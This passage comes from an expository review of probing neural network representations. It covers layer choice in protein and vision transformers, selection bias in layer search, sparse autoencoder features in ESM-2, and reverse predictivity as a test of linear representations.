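This is good evidence because only the objective changed between the two sets of curves. Depth alone therefore doesn't make a transformer's late layers poor. Odonnat and colleagues saw the same pattern in a vision transformer trained to classify labelled photographs. Its middle layers could be better than its last on images with added noise or altered contrast, but after fine-tuning on those images, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer.

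The mismatch doesn't explain why whole-protein tasks differ so much from one another. None of them resembles filling in a hidden residue, yet fluorescence peaks early and melting temperature often peaks at the end. The type of protein in the dataset seems to matter. Two tasks on the same dataset usually gave curves of similar shape, with a mean correlation of 0.98 for the two cell-location tasks and 0.85 for melting temperature and species, but only 0.68 for the two fluorescence tasks. Joeres and colleagues do not determine the cause.

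They also report no fixed progression from simple to complex properties, which seems to conflict with the order of biological concepts that the Mila researchers found. The two results are not directly comparable, because most of the Mila concepts describe residues or stretches of a chain, while most of these tasks use an average over the whole protein.

### How many labels it takes to choose

If theory cannot predict the best layer, researchers have to test them all, but they can do so on a small part of the data. Joeres and colleagues repeated the search with ever smaller samples and found that 15% of the data consistently led to a layer with at least 95% of the best layer's performance. Smaller samples hurt the search less for larger models. Their software, PLMSommelier, runs this search with five random samples, warns the user if the results differ between samples, and removes all layers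 above the chosen one. If several layers score within 2% of the best, it chooses the shallowest, which makes the shortened model faster.

The 95% criterion is easy to meet when scores vary little between layers. For secondary structure in ESM-2 650M, the last layer reaches 99% of the best score, so hardly any sample could lead to a bad choice of layer. The criterion is harder to meet for fluorescence. When the task is to tell glowing mutants from dark ones, the same model's last layer reaches only 53% of the best score.

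Whether 15% is enough also depends on the size of the dataset. The smallest dataset in these experiments had about 12,000 proteins, so 15% was about 1,800. A laboratory with 300 measured proteins would have 45 for choosing a layer, and the experiments give no evidence that 45 is enough.

### Early features and intrinsic dimension

Li, Amini and colleagues, whose protein models with shuffled weights served as a baseline earlier, reached a related conclusion in *Feature Reuse and Scaling*. Pretraining improved performance on nearly all their tasks, but most did not keep improving with more pretraining. Performance on those tasks relied on low-level features that the models learn early in pretraining.

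Features learned early in training may also sit early in the network, though the two are distinct. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) followed the language model Pythia through training and found that the first layers changed very little after the initial phase, while the middle layers changed most. If protein models train similarly, features learned early would sit largely in the shallow layers. That would fit the early peak for fluorescence, where Joeres and colleagues suspect that a probe needs only the local sequence around a mutation.

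It would be convenient to find the best layer without any labels. Valeriani and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, proposed a way to do so based on intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points actually varies. Points on a curved sheet in a space of 1,280 dimensions have an intrinsic dimension of 2. The usual estimator needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points have intrinsic dimension d and are spread evenly at that scale, then

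P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−d)

for x ≥ 1. Half of the ratios therefore exceed 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line but only 1.07 in ten dimensions, where the two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. The estimator picks the d that best fits the observed ratios.

Valeriani and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension rose in the first layers of the protein and image transformers they studied and fell in the middle layers. They recommended using a layer at the low point after this first peak, where relationships such as shared ancestry between proteins were easiest to find.

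Joeres and colleagues used the same estimator on their wider range of tasks. Intrinsic dimension stayed below 10 for most datasets and layers, and it did not predict which layer a probe would do best on. Neither did the share of variance in the first ten principal components, or how much a protein's nearest neighbours change from one layer to the next. This makes sense because none of these measures uses the labels. For example, two layers might both spread proteins over a five-dimensional surface, with stability increasing along a straight line in one and along a tight spiral in the other. They would have the same intrinsic dimension, but a linear probe would succeed only on the first.

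### Eight places inside a block

A transformer layer, or block, can be probed at several places. Odonnat and colleagues trained more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models, at eight places in each block. Their vision experiments cover 15 models and 18 image datasets, or 270 model-dataset pairs. The table lists the eight places in the order a block computes them. For each place, it shows the share of pairs in which a probe there, at its best depth, had the highest accuracy across all places and depths.

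| Place in the block | Best place (% of pairs) |
|---|---|
| First normalisation, which rescales the input | 6.3 |
| Output of the attention heads | 7.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 3.7 |
| Second normalisation | 9.3 |
| Feedforward network, first weighted sums | 0.4 |
| Feedforward network, after the nonlinear function | 64.8 |
| Feedforward network, output | 2.2 |
| Residual stream at the end of the block | 5.9 |

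The usual choice is the residual stream at the end of the last block. The gain of any other place m in layer ℓ is its accuracy minus the accuracy there:

g(ℓ, m) = acc(ℓ, m) − acc(last layer, residual stream)

Odonnat and colleagues use g to define three maximum gains. The layer gain is the largest g across layers, using only the residual stream. The module gain is the largest g across places within the last layer. The joint gain is the largest g across all combinations of layer and place, so it is never smaller than the other two.

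In vision models, choosing which module to probe tended to help more than choosing which layer. Choosing the best layer of the residual stream recovered on average 32% of the gain from choosing both. Probing the nonlinear activations in the last block, with no search, recovered 42%, and choosing the best layer for these activations recovered 78%. The layer mattered more in nine language models. In eight of them, the best place to probe was the second normalisation, usually between 50% and 70% of the way through the model.

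Probing the activations of the last block instead of the residual stream improves accuracy modestly. In the versions with 307 million weights, it raised mean accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for ViT, 1.3 for DINOv2, 0.7 for AIMv2 and 0.4 for DINOv3. It can also lower accuracy. In the smallest ViT, accuracy fell on all 18 datasets, from an average of 61.8% to 55.2%, although activations from earlier blocks did well. Across all models, probing the activations improved accuracy in 64% of comparisons.

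### Is it only the extra dimensions?

The feedforward network expands each vector before compressing it again. In ViT and DINOv2 models with 307 million weights, the residual stream has 1,024 numbers per patch and the expanded activation has 4,096. A linear probe on the activation therefore has four times as many weights per class, and Lu and colleagues showed with untrained random networks how much adding dimensions can help.

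Odonnat and colleagues address this by comparing the activations with the weighted sums that the nonlinear function takes as input, which have the same number of dimensions. The table gives mean accuracy over the 18 datasets for the last block of the models with 307 million weights.

| Model | Residual stream (%) | Weighted sums (%) | Activations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0 | 64.3 | 68.2 |
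| DINOv2 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| DINOv3 | 79.8 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| AIMv2 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

The weighted sums do worse than the narrower residual stream, and Odonnat and colleagues conclude that size alone cannot explain the advantage of the activations. That is correct, but the control tests only a linear expansion. The 4,096 sums are linear combinations of the 1,024 numbers in the second normalisation, plus constants. They therefore vary in at most 1,024 independent directions, and a linear probe on them can compute nothing that a linear probe on the normalisation could not. The comparison rules out an advantage from having more weights to fit, but leaves open whether any nonlinear expansion to 4,096 dimensions would help as much as the trained one.

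The activations may also work better because the nonlinear function is applied before the average over patches that the probe receives. Suppose two images have two patches each, and a weighted sum is 1 and −1 on the patches of the first image and 0 on both patches of the second. The weighted sums average to 0 for both images, but if max(0, z) is applied first, the averages are 0.5 and 0, and the probe can separate the images. These models use smoother functions, which have a similar effect.

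A stricter control would pass the output of the second normalisation through random weights to 4,096 dimensions, apply the same nonlinear function and then average. One could also project the trained activations onto 1,024 random directions and check whether the advantage remains. Until someone runs such a test, the 64.8% result is good evidence about where to place a probe but much weaker evidence about where a network represents an image's class.

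### The disagreement over vision models

Before these results, two studies from 2025 had reached opposite conclusions about which layer to probe in vision models. Skean and colleagues mainly studied language models, where some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task. They also probed five vision transformers on ImageNet. Accuracy rose through to the last layers in ViT, DINOv2, MAE and BEiT, which learns to reconstruct hidden patches. Only AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image from those before it, peaked in the middle. They concluded that predicting the next element causes the peak in both images and text.

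In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that performance often peaked before the last layer. Their network, which has 1.9 billion weights, learned to match images and videos with captions, like CLIP. They compared its layers with those of AIMv2 and DINOv2 on tasks that included object detection, depth estimation, tracking and questions about images. For most tasks, they trained a separate decoder or adapted a language model. Their network's middle layers came close to AIMv2 on language tasks and to DINOv2 on spatial ones, but in almost every case performance then fell steeply towards the output. DINOv2 also peaked before the end on questions about images, as did AIMv2 on tracking and detection. Performance declined less on tasks closer to the model's pretraining objective.

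An object detection experiment by Bolya and colleagues helps explain the decline. They made a series of changes to CLIP's training, such as gradually increasing the image resolution. Together these raised the best layer's detection score by almost 10 points, while the last layer stopped improving after an early change. They suggest that the final layers, about six in the network they tested, work as a decoder that builds the single vector to be matched with a caption and loses detail about individual places in the image. The best layer also kept improving as the networks grew, while the last layer stagnated, so a researcher who probed only the last layer would have concluded that larger networks of this kind are no better at detection.

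The choice of layer does not fully explain CLIP's poor depth scores in El Banani and colleagues' comparison, because their probe combined several layers. The changes in training more likely explain why Bolya and colleagues' network does so much better on depth.

The two studies mostly tested different things. Skean and colleagues used ImageNet, which is close to their models' training data (MAE's training images came from it), so their result shows that the last layer is good for classifying familiar kinds of photograph. Most of Bolya and colleagues' tasks are further from their models' training data.

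The 2026 data support this reading. Odonnat and colleagues retested ViT and DINOv2 on many more kinds of image. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten common types of object), probing the best place in DINOv2 scored only 0.1 points higher than probing the last residual stream. On Quickdraw (rough line drawings), the gap was 8.4 points, and intermediate layers clearly beat the last one in all four model families. Predicting the next element cannot be the main reason intermediate layers do better, since AIMv2, the only family trained that way, had an average joint gain of 1.8 points, compared with 4.4 for ViT, 2.4 for DINOv2 and 1.7 for DINOv3. However, AIMv2 also learned to predict text, so it is not a direct retest of AIM.

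Across the 18 datasets, the joint gain rose with the average error of the usual probe (a rank correlation of 0.87). This is partly arithmetic, because a probe that is already right 99.6% of the time can gain at most 0.4 points. More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on normal CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on versions with added noise, blur, snow or altered contrast. As the damage worsened, the gain grew and the best layer moved earlier. The families that had processed the most image patches in pretraining also had the least to gain, but this is only suggestive because there were only four families and they differed in many other ways.

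### Choosing a layer without inflating its score

Testing every layer on the same data and reporting the highest score overstates all these gains, because the layer that scores highest does so partly by chance.

Suppose a network has 33 layers, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests them on 200 proteins. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points. With independent errors, the highest of 33 scores would on average be 2.1 standard errors too high, and the "best" layer would seem to reach almost 77%. In practice the errors are correlated, because every layer is tested on the same proteins. The expected inflation is roughly

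c × √(1 − ρ) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true accuracy, n the number of test examples, ρ the correlation between the errors of two layers, and c a number that grows slowly with the number of places tried (2.1 for 33 places, 2.7 for 192). A correlation of 0.75 would halve the inflation, to 3.4 points. That is still larger than many of the differences between models in the literature.

Odonnat and colleagues say they selected the best place to probe by test accuracy, and they call their maximum gains upper bounds. The amount by which this selection inflates the gain depends on the dataset. A model with 24 blocks has 192 places to choose from. On a set of 1,880 photographs of textures, where the usual probe on DINOv2 gets 81.6%, selection alone would produce an apparent gain of about 1.2 points if the correlation were 0.75. The reported gain is also 1.2 points, so it may be entirely luck.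 On Quickdraw, with 34,500 test drawings, the same calculation gives less than 0.4 points, far below the reported 8.4.

Joeres and colleagues computed all their scores on the validation set, so they chose the best layer and evaluated it on the same examples. Their large differences, such as the fall from 0.843 to 0.217 for folds in ESM-C, are still reliable. But differences in the third decimal place are not, and many of the last layer's narrow losses were that small.

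The remedy is to choose the layer on the validation set, like any other setting of the probe, and evaluate only that layer on the test set. If there are too few examples for separate training, validation and test sets, researchers can use nested cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts and set one aside. Using only the other four, they choose a layer by cross-validation and fit the probe, then score it on the part they set aside. They repeat this for each part and average the five scores. They may end up choosing different layers in different rounds, which is a warning that the data are insufficient to identify the best one. Anyone who uses a tool such as PLMSommelier should likewise give it only the training portion, since a sample of the whole dataset would include test proteins.

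For proteins, the validation set must be as distantly related to the training set as the test set is. If it contains relatives of the training proteins and the test set does not, the search will favour layers from which a probe can recognise protein families, and these may be the wrong layers for new families. The baselines need the same layer search. Comparing the best of 33 trained layers with only the last layer of an untrained network favours the trained network, because only its layer was selected for a high score.

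## In what form is a decodable property stored?

A successful linear probe finds a set of weights that predicts a property from the activations at some layer. At least three kinds of representation allow this. A single unit may encode the property. The property may instead be encoded along a direction across many units, so that only a weighted sum of them tracks it. Or it may be one weak signal among the many that a probe could read, and explain almost none of the variation in the activations. The probe can score the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires other measurements.

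### Units that detect one concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted how many units of a convolutional network match a concept that people have a word for. They combined several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for about 1,200 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. A unit here is one channel, and the procedure for each unit has three steps:

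1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark every pixel above the threshold.
3. Compare the marked pixels M with the pixels L that carry a concept's label, summing over images:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The score for a unit and a concept is their intersection over union, the number of pixels that the unit marks and the concept also covers, divided by the number in at least one of the two sets. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the concept covers 200 and they share 40, the score is 40/260, or 0.15. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and they rate a layer by the number of different concepts its units detect. The method trains no probe, so a high score can't come from a probe learning the concept by itself.

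The threshold of 0.04 is low, and even good detectors overlap only partly with their concepts. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show a ResNet unit for trains that scores 0.29 and one for houses that scores 0.14. Scores are low partly because of the 0.5% rule. If sky covered 10% of all pixels, a perfect sky unit could mark at most a twentieth of the sky, for a score of 0.05. Separately, human raters checked the labels for interpretable units in AlexNet. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

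An earlier study had found single units no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognise places. A rotation replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all the units and preserves every distance and angle. With just two units, d for dogs and c for cars, a rotation by 45° gives

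u = (d + c)/√2 and v = (c − d)/√2

Now u responds to both dogs and cars, and neither new unit responds only to dogs. A linear probe can detect dogs as well as before, because (u − v)/√2 equals d.

Randomly rotating all 256 units reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Concepts therefore line up with AlexNet's units much more often than with arbitrary directions. A linear probe could not have revealed this, because its accuracy is the same before and after the rotation. The alignment plausibly arises because the rectified linear function acts on each unit separately, which makes the units special directions for the network.

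Bau and colleagues also found that the number of detectors varied independently of accuracy when they changed the training. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, left AlexNet's accuracy almost unchanged (50.5% compared with 50.0%) but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Networks trained without labels had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

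### Concepts spread over several units

AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, too few to give each of about 1,200 concepts its own unit. When Bau and colleagues tripled the number of units to 768, the layer detected more concepts and the network's accuracy stayed nearly the same. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more concepts. Either the task requires no more concepts, or the network cannot separate more of them.

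*Net2Vec* (2018) argues that studying single units by their strongest responses favours cases that are easy to interpret but unrepresentative of the whole layer. The method learns a weight for each filter so that the weighted combination detects a concept, and compares that combination with the best single filter. Most concepts needed several filters, and many filters helped to encode several concepts.

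A single filter is a special case of a weighted combination, so with enough data the combination should never do worse. The number of filters a concept needs is therefore better evidence of how the concept is stored than the fact that the combination performs better. Like a linear probe, the method misses concepts that only a nonlinear combination of filters would reveal.

These results are compatible with the rotation experiment. If a concept depends mainly on a few units, one of them may overlap with it well enough to count as a detector, while the others still add accuracy. A random rotation spreads the concept over all 256 units, so no single unit overlaps with it enough to count.

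### More concepts than dimensions

Sharing units may allow a network to represent more concepts than it has units. This is called superposition. The directions of the concepts cannot then all be at right angles, so each concept slightly disturbs the readings of others. For example, two units can hold three concepts whose directions are 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. The table shows its dot product with each direction.

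| Concepts present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If at most two of the concepts occur together, a positive reading for a concept means that it is present. When all three occur, the vector is the same as when none does, so no probe can distinguish these two cases. Superposition therefore loses little information if concepts are rare, because many of them seldom occur at once. The first unit in the example responds to all three concepts, which shows why single units can be hard to interpret.

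A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without labels. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from the list:

f(x) = max(0, Ex + b₁)

x̂ = Df(x) + b₂

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. In the basic version, training adjusts E, D, b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of directions, and researchers then check which of them match known labels, whereas a probe starts from a label and finds a direction for it.

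### Sparse features in protein models

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the version of ESM-2 with 8 million weights, expanding each residue's vector from 320 numbers to 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, an expert-annotated protein database, and counted a match when the F1 score exceeded 0.5 on both validation and test proteins.

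Their F1 score measures precision by residue but recall by domain. One feature fires on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of residues long. It has no false positives and finds every such domain in the test set, but its ordinary F1 score would be close to zero because it covers only 1.1% of the domains' residues.

The table shows the highest counts for any layer. The neurons are the 320 numbers themselves. As a control, Simon and Zou also trained autoencoders on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights.

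| Tested | Number per layer | Matches | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| Sparse features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Sparse features, shuffled weights | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

There are 32 times as many features as neurons, which explains much of the difference in matches. Of the features, 25% matched a concept, compared with 14% of neurons. Having more features also gives more chances to match each concept. But the control had just as many features and none matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the matches must come from ESM-2's training. The control did yield hundreds of features for individual amino acids, which a network receives as input and doesn't need to learn.

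Simon and Zou conclude that ESM-2 represents most concepts in superposition. Their result shows that most concepts do not line up with single neurons, but a rotation could also cause this. The 143 concepts they found could all have directions at right angles in a 320-dimensional space, so their number does not require superposition. The 2,548 matching features do not establish superposition either, because the autoencoder was built with 10,240 features and many of them match the same concept.

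Features that match the same concept can differ in scope. Simon and Zou found a group of three features that respond to the barrel-shaped part of certain bacterial membrane receptors. One fires almost only on these receptors (F1 of 0.998), while the other two also fire on other barrels (0.79 and 0.61). *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that ESM-2 represents a protein by combining general features with family-specific ones.

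Adams and colleagues also trained linear probes on the features, instead of the original activations, to predict a protein's heat stability and location in the cell. The weights of an ordinary probe are hard to interpret because a single neuron rarely has a clear meaning. When a feature has a large weight, one can look up the residues that activate that feature. Adams and colleagues did this and found sequence patterns already known to affect both properties. The approach could also help show whether a probe detects a protein's function or only its family, because large weights on family-specific features would suggest the latter.

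### How far the features can be trusted

Database labels describe only some features, and often only roughly. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) asked whether the local shape of the protein chain predicts where a feature fires. They described the 21 residues around each position by 44 numbers, such as curvature, twist and nearby contacts, along with rough amino-acid composition. For each feature, they trained a nonlinear classifier to predict from these numbers which residues the feature fires on.

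In the fourth of ESM-2's six layers, the classifier beat shuffled labels for 93% of features, but most of its predictions were weak. Setlur and colleagues scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0.01 for guessing, because a feature fires on only about 1% of residues. Among the features with a significant link to geometry, 82% scored below 0.3 and only 6% above 0.6. Geometry is therefore related to most features but describes few of them well. AlphaFold predicted most of the structures, so the classifier may also have learned regularities of AlphaFold's output.

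Geometry helped separate features with the same database label. For example, four features matched the label for one ATPase domain but fired on different helices or on the stretches between them. In the fourth layer, geometry distinguished 78% of features that shared a label. Setlur and colleagues counted two features as different if their classifiers relied on different descriptors, but when the classifiers are weak, that difference could be noise. The four ATPase features are more convincing because geometry predicted each of them well (above 0.65). Even so, ESM-2 itself may not divide the domain into four parts. A sparse autoencoder with more features tends to split concepts more finely, so the number of parts depends partly on the size the researchers chose.

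The features also have to preserve the information the network uses. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* replaced the activations of the 3-billion-weight ESM-2 with their reconstructions. With fewer than ten active features per residue, the cross-entropy for predicting amino acids rose by 2.5 to 3.0. Guessing evenly among the 20 amino acids gives a cross-entropy of ln 20, or about 3.0. The rise approached zero only when more than 100 features were active. Predicting a protein's shape required fewer active features; 8 to 32 gave reasonable results on 17 proteins.

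The same paper notes that autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features. A feature found in one training run is therefore not necessarily a basic part of the network. *ProtSAE* (2025) reports that a feature can also still mix several biological concepts, and proposes using labels during training to keep them apart.

### Other ways to divide the activations

In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) trained a diffusion model to turn random noise into realistic ESM-2 activations, then used that model's units, which they call meta-neurons, as candidate detectors. This method does not assume sparse features or straight directions.

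For each of 110 Swiss-Prot concepts, the best single unit was chosen on one half of the proteins and tested on the other half. The residues without the concept came from the same proteins as those with it, so a unit could not score well just by identifying the protein. The score is the AUC, the probability that the unit ranks a random residue with the concept above a random one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

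| Source of the single unit | ESM-2, 8 million weights | ESM-2, 650 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model's meta-neurons | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| Simon and Zou's sparse features | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| ESM-2's feedforward neurons | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| ESM-2's residual stream | 0.833 | 0.872 |

The best meta-neuron beat the best sparse feature for 104 of the 110 concepts in the small model and 105 in the large one. But most of this advantage came from concentrating the same information in fewer units. A linear combination of sparse features could explain about three quarters of the variance of a typical winning meta-neuron. A probe on 20 sparse features matched the meta-neuron for 94 of those 104 concepts in the small model and 101 of those 105 in the large one. The number of units needed to decode a concept therefore depends on how one divides up the activations as well as on ESM-2 itself.

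The sparse features barely beat the residual stream in this test, although Simon and Zou matched 143 concepts to features and only 15 to neurons. Much of the gap is probably due to the metrics, since this test used AUC and Simon and Zou used F1. Suppose 10 of 1,000 residues have a concept, and a neuron fires on 8 of them and on 198 others. The neuron ranks residues fairly well, so its AUC is fairly high, but only 4% of the residues it fires on have the concept, so its F1 is only 0.07. Sparse features seem much better at firing only where a concept is present, but only slightly better at ranking residues. In the small model, ESM-2's own feedforward neurons had a higher AUC than the sparse features.

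### Why random features can be enough

Single units and sparse features are both directions that someone can try to interpret, but a probe can also succeed when the property has no special place in the representation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from the mathematical fact that a linear probe can read almost any smooth property from a sufficiently wide random network. This fact explains the effect that Lu and colleagues' experiments with random networks, described earlier, showed for proteins.

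Imagine the set of all units that one could create by drawing weights at random. For a sufficiently smooth property z, one can choose a weight β for every possible unit so that the average of β times the unit's output equals z for every input. A real network contains only d of these units. If a linear probe gives each one its β divided by d, its prediction is an average over a random sample, like the result of an opinion poll. The squared error of such an average shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For k properties, the expected error is at most

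kK²R²/d

where K is the largest output that a unit can have and R measures how large the weights β must be. R is greater for properties that depend on the input in a complicated way. The random network has learned nothing about z, yet a wide enough one makes the error as small as desired.

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish two extremes, which they call a linear world model and a kernel machine. In a linear world model, the properties account for nearly all the variance of the representation. In a kernel machine, the representation is a large collection of nonlinear functions of the input, and the properties lie along directions that carry little of the variance. A linear probe can predict the properties with an R² of 1 in both cases.

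### Predicting the activations from the property

To distinguish the two, Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the probe and predict the activations f from the properties z. Reverse predictivity is the share of the activations' variance that the best linear prediction explains:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

E stands for the average over inputs, and W and μ are the matrix and constants that give the smallest error. A low value does not necessarily mean that the properties have a minor role, because a few properties can only explain a few directions. If z contains r independent properties, reverse R² cannot exceed

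ceiling = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where λ₁ to λ_d are the variances of the representation along its principal components, from largest to smallest. Principal components are directions at right angles to each other, chosen so that each captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

Suppose a property lies on a direction with variance 1, and an unrelated signal lies on another with variance 9. A probe that reads only the first direction gets a forward R² of 1. Predicting both directions from the property explains all the variance in the first and none in the second, so reverse R² is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The ceiling for a single property is 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9, which it would reach if it lay on the larger direction. The table compares this case with two others.

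| Variance of the property | Unrelated variance | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, on one direction | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 9, spread over nine directions | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1, on one direction | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the property explains as much as any single property could, whereas in the first row a far stronger signal overshadows it. Only the ceiling, the most that any single property could explain, distinguishes the two cases.

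Kutluozen and colleagues checked the measure on small simulated networks whose inputs were fixed random functions of two numbers. With 1,024 units, a linear probe recovered both numbers perfectly from an untrained network and from two trained ones, but the reverse R² differed:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| Trained to report the two numbers | 1.00 | 0.78 |
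| The same, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Weight decay penalises large weights. An output layer needs large weights to read a weak signal, so the penalty favours networks that put the two numbers on strong directions. A network can therefore solve its task perfectly with or without a linear world model, and the difference here came from weight decay.

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) compares properties in speech and text networks by predicting the activations from the properties, the reverse of ordinary probing. In wav2vec2, a speech network, ordinary probes identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these figures do not show which property shapes the activations more. The reversed method uses all the properties together, then removes one group at a time. The rise in unexplained variance is what that group contributes beyond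 the others. If a probe for grammatical category succeeds only by recognising words, removing the categories while keeping the words should not raise the unexplained variance. In the experiments, grammatical and word features each explained variance that the other features did not. The same comparison could help to separate a protein's function from its family in protein models.

### Positions in drawn scenes

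To test pretrained networks on images whose properties they knew completely, Kutluozen and colleagues wrote SVG-World, a program that draws four people and two animals in either an underwater scene or a western landscape. The same list of numbers determines the layout in both styles. They drew 10,000 scenes in each style and probed for the horizontal position and depth of each figure, 12 numbers in all.

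A linear probe recovered the positions, with a mean R² of 0.88, from the summary vector that DINOv3 computes for a whole image. The positions explained only 18% of the vector's variance, compared with 2% for the same network with random weights, so the high R² does not by itself show that positions are a main part of the representation. In the underwater style, the ceiling was 0.61. DINOv3 reached 35% of it, and the random network reached 5%.

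Probes decoded the positions better from larger DINOv3 models, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of those models' activation variance. The table gives averages over both styles from a second round of tests, in which the researchers tuned each probe's penalty on large weights. Tuning improved the results most for random networks, because their activations vary less and a fixed penalty therefore restricts their probes more. For the base model, it raised the random network's forward R² from 0.33 to 0.66.

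| DINOv3 model | Numbers per image | Forward R², trained | Forward R², random | Reverse R², trained | Share of ceiling, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.257 | 0.38 |
| Base | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.188 | 0.31 |
| Large | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.169 | 0.26 |

The random networks improved with size much more than the trained ones, as expected from the argument about random features. Pretraining added 0.41 to the small model's forward R² but only 0.17 to the large model's. The positions' share of the variance falls with size, presumably because larger models also represent more about each image. The trained models' forward R² still rises, so it doesn't show by itself how prominent the positions are.

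Raw pixels are a stronger baseline for DINOv3 than random weights. From the pixels of images shrunk to a 32 by 32 grid, Kutluozen and colleagues got a forward R² of 0.995 and a reverse R² of 0.17, which is 42% of the ceiling. By these measures, positions are at least as prominent in the pixels as in the base model's vector. The comparison with random weights therefore shows that pretraining preserves positions much better than random layers do, but not that it makes them more prominent than they were in the image. The simple scenes, in which each figure moves within its own lane, probably raise the pixel scores.

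### Strong directions and new drawing styles

A further measure, spectral concentration, shows whether the properties lie along the strongest directions of the representation. Kutluozen and colleagues keep the top r principal components, where r is again the number of independent properties, rescale each to a variance of 1, and calculate reverse R² on these components alone. The result is the share of a leading component's variance that is a linear function of the properties, averaged over the r components. In the example with variances of 1 and 9, it would be 0 because the single leading component is the unrelated signal.

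For the 12 positions, spectral concentration was 0.26 in the base DINOv3 and 0.03 in the random version. Capturing 90% of the variance that the positions can predict took the top 17 components in DINOv3 and the top 55 to 59 in the random versions. Pretraining thus encodes the positions along higher-variance directions, though most of the variation along those directions comes from something else.

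In the last test, Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe on one drawing style and applied it to the other, after subtracting each style's average activation. For DINOv3, with its patch vectors averaged, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the random network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The difference between the two networks hardly changed. They consider this their strongest evidence that pretraining produces directions for position that do not depend on style.

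Other results weaken this conclusion. Correlation does not measure errors of scale, which were very large. Even after the researchers corrected these errors using half of the new style's scenes, DINOv3's summary vector gave an R² of only 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.02 or less for random weights. CLIP transferred hardly better than its random version (0.34 versus 0.31), and a trained ResNet-50 transferred worse than a random one (0.27 versus 0.46). The evidence for directions shared between styles is therefore good for DINOv3 but does not extend to pretrained networks in general.

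### When reverse predictivity misleads

A high reverse R² can come from the images rather than the network. On dSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a plain background, the properties explained 61% of the variance in an untrained DINOv3 and 9% in the trained one, although they could be decoded better from the trained one (0.42 against 0.16). In such images a few properties determine most of the pixels, and the untrained network's output varied along only about two directions. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 labelled attributes, the trained DINOv3 scored higher, as expected, reaching 28% of its ceiling against 7% for the untrained one.

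The result also depends on how researchers encode the properties. On 3D Shapes, another set of simple images, the trained DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.56 below the random network's when hues and other cyclic properties were coded as points on a circle and categories were left out. It was 0.08 above the random network's when every property was coded as a position in an ordered list. The encoding changed whether the trained or random network scored higher in two of the six combinations of network and benchmark, so reverse R² cannot be used to rank networks in general.

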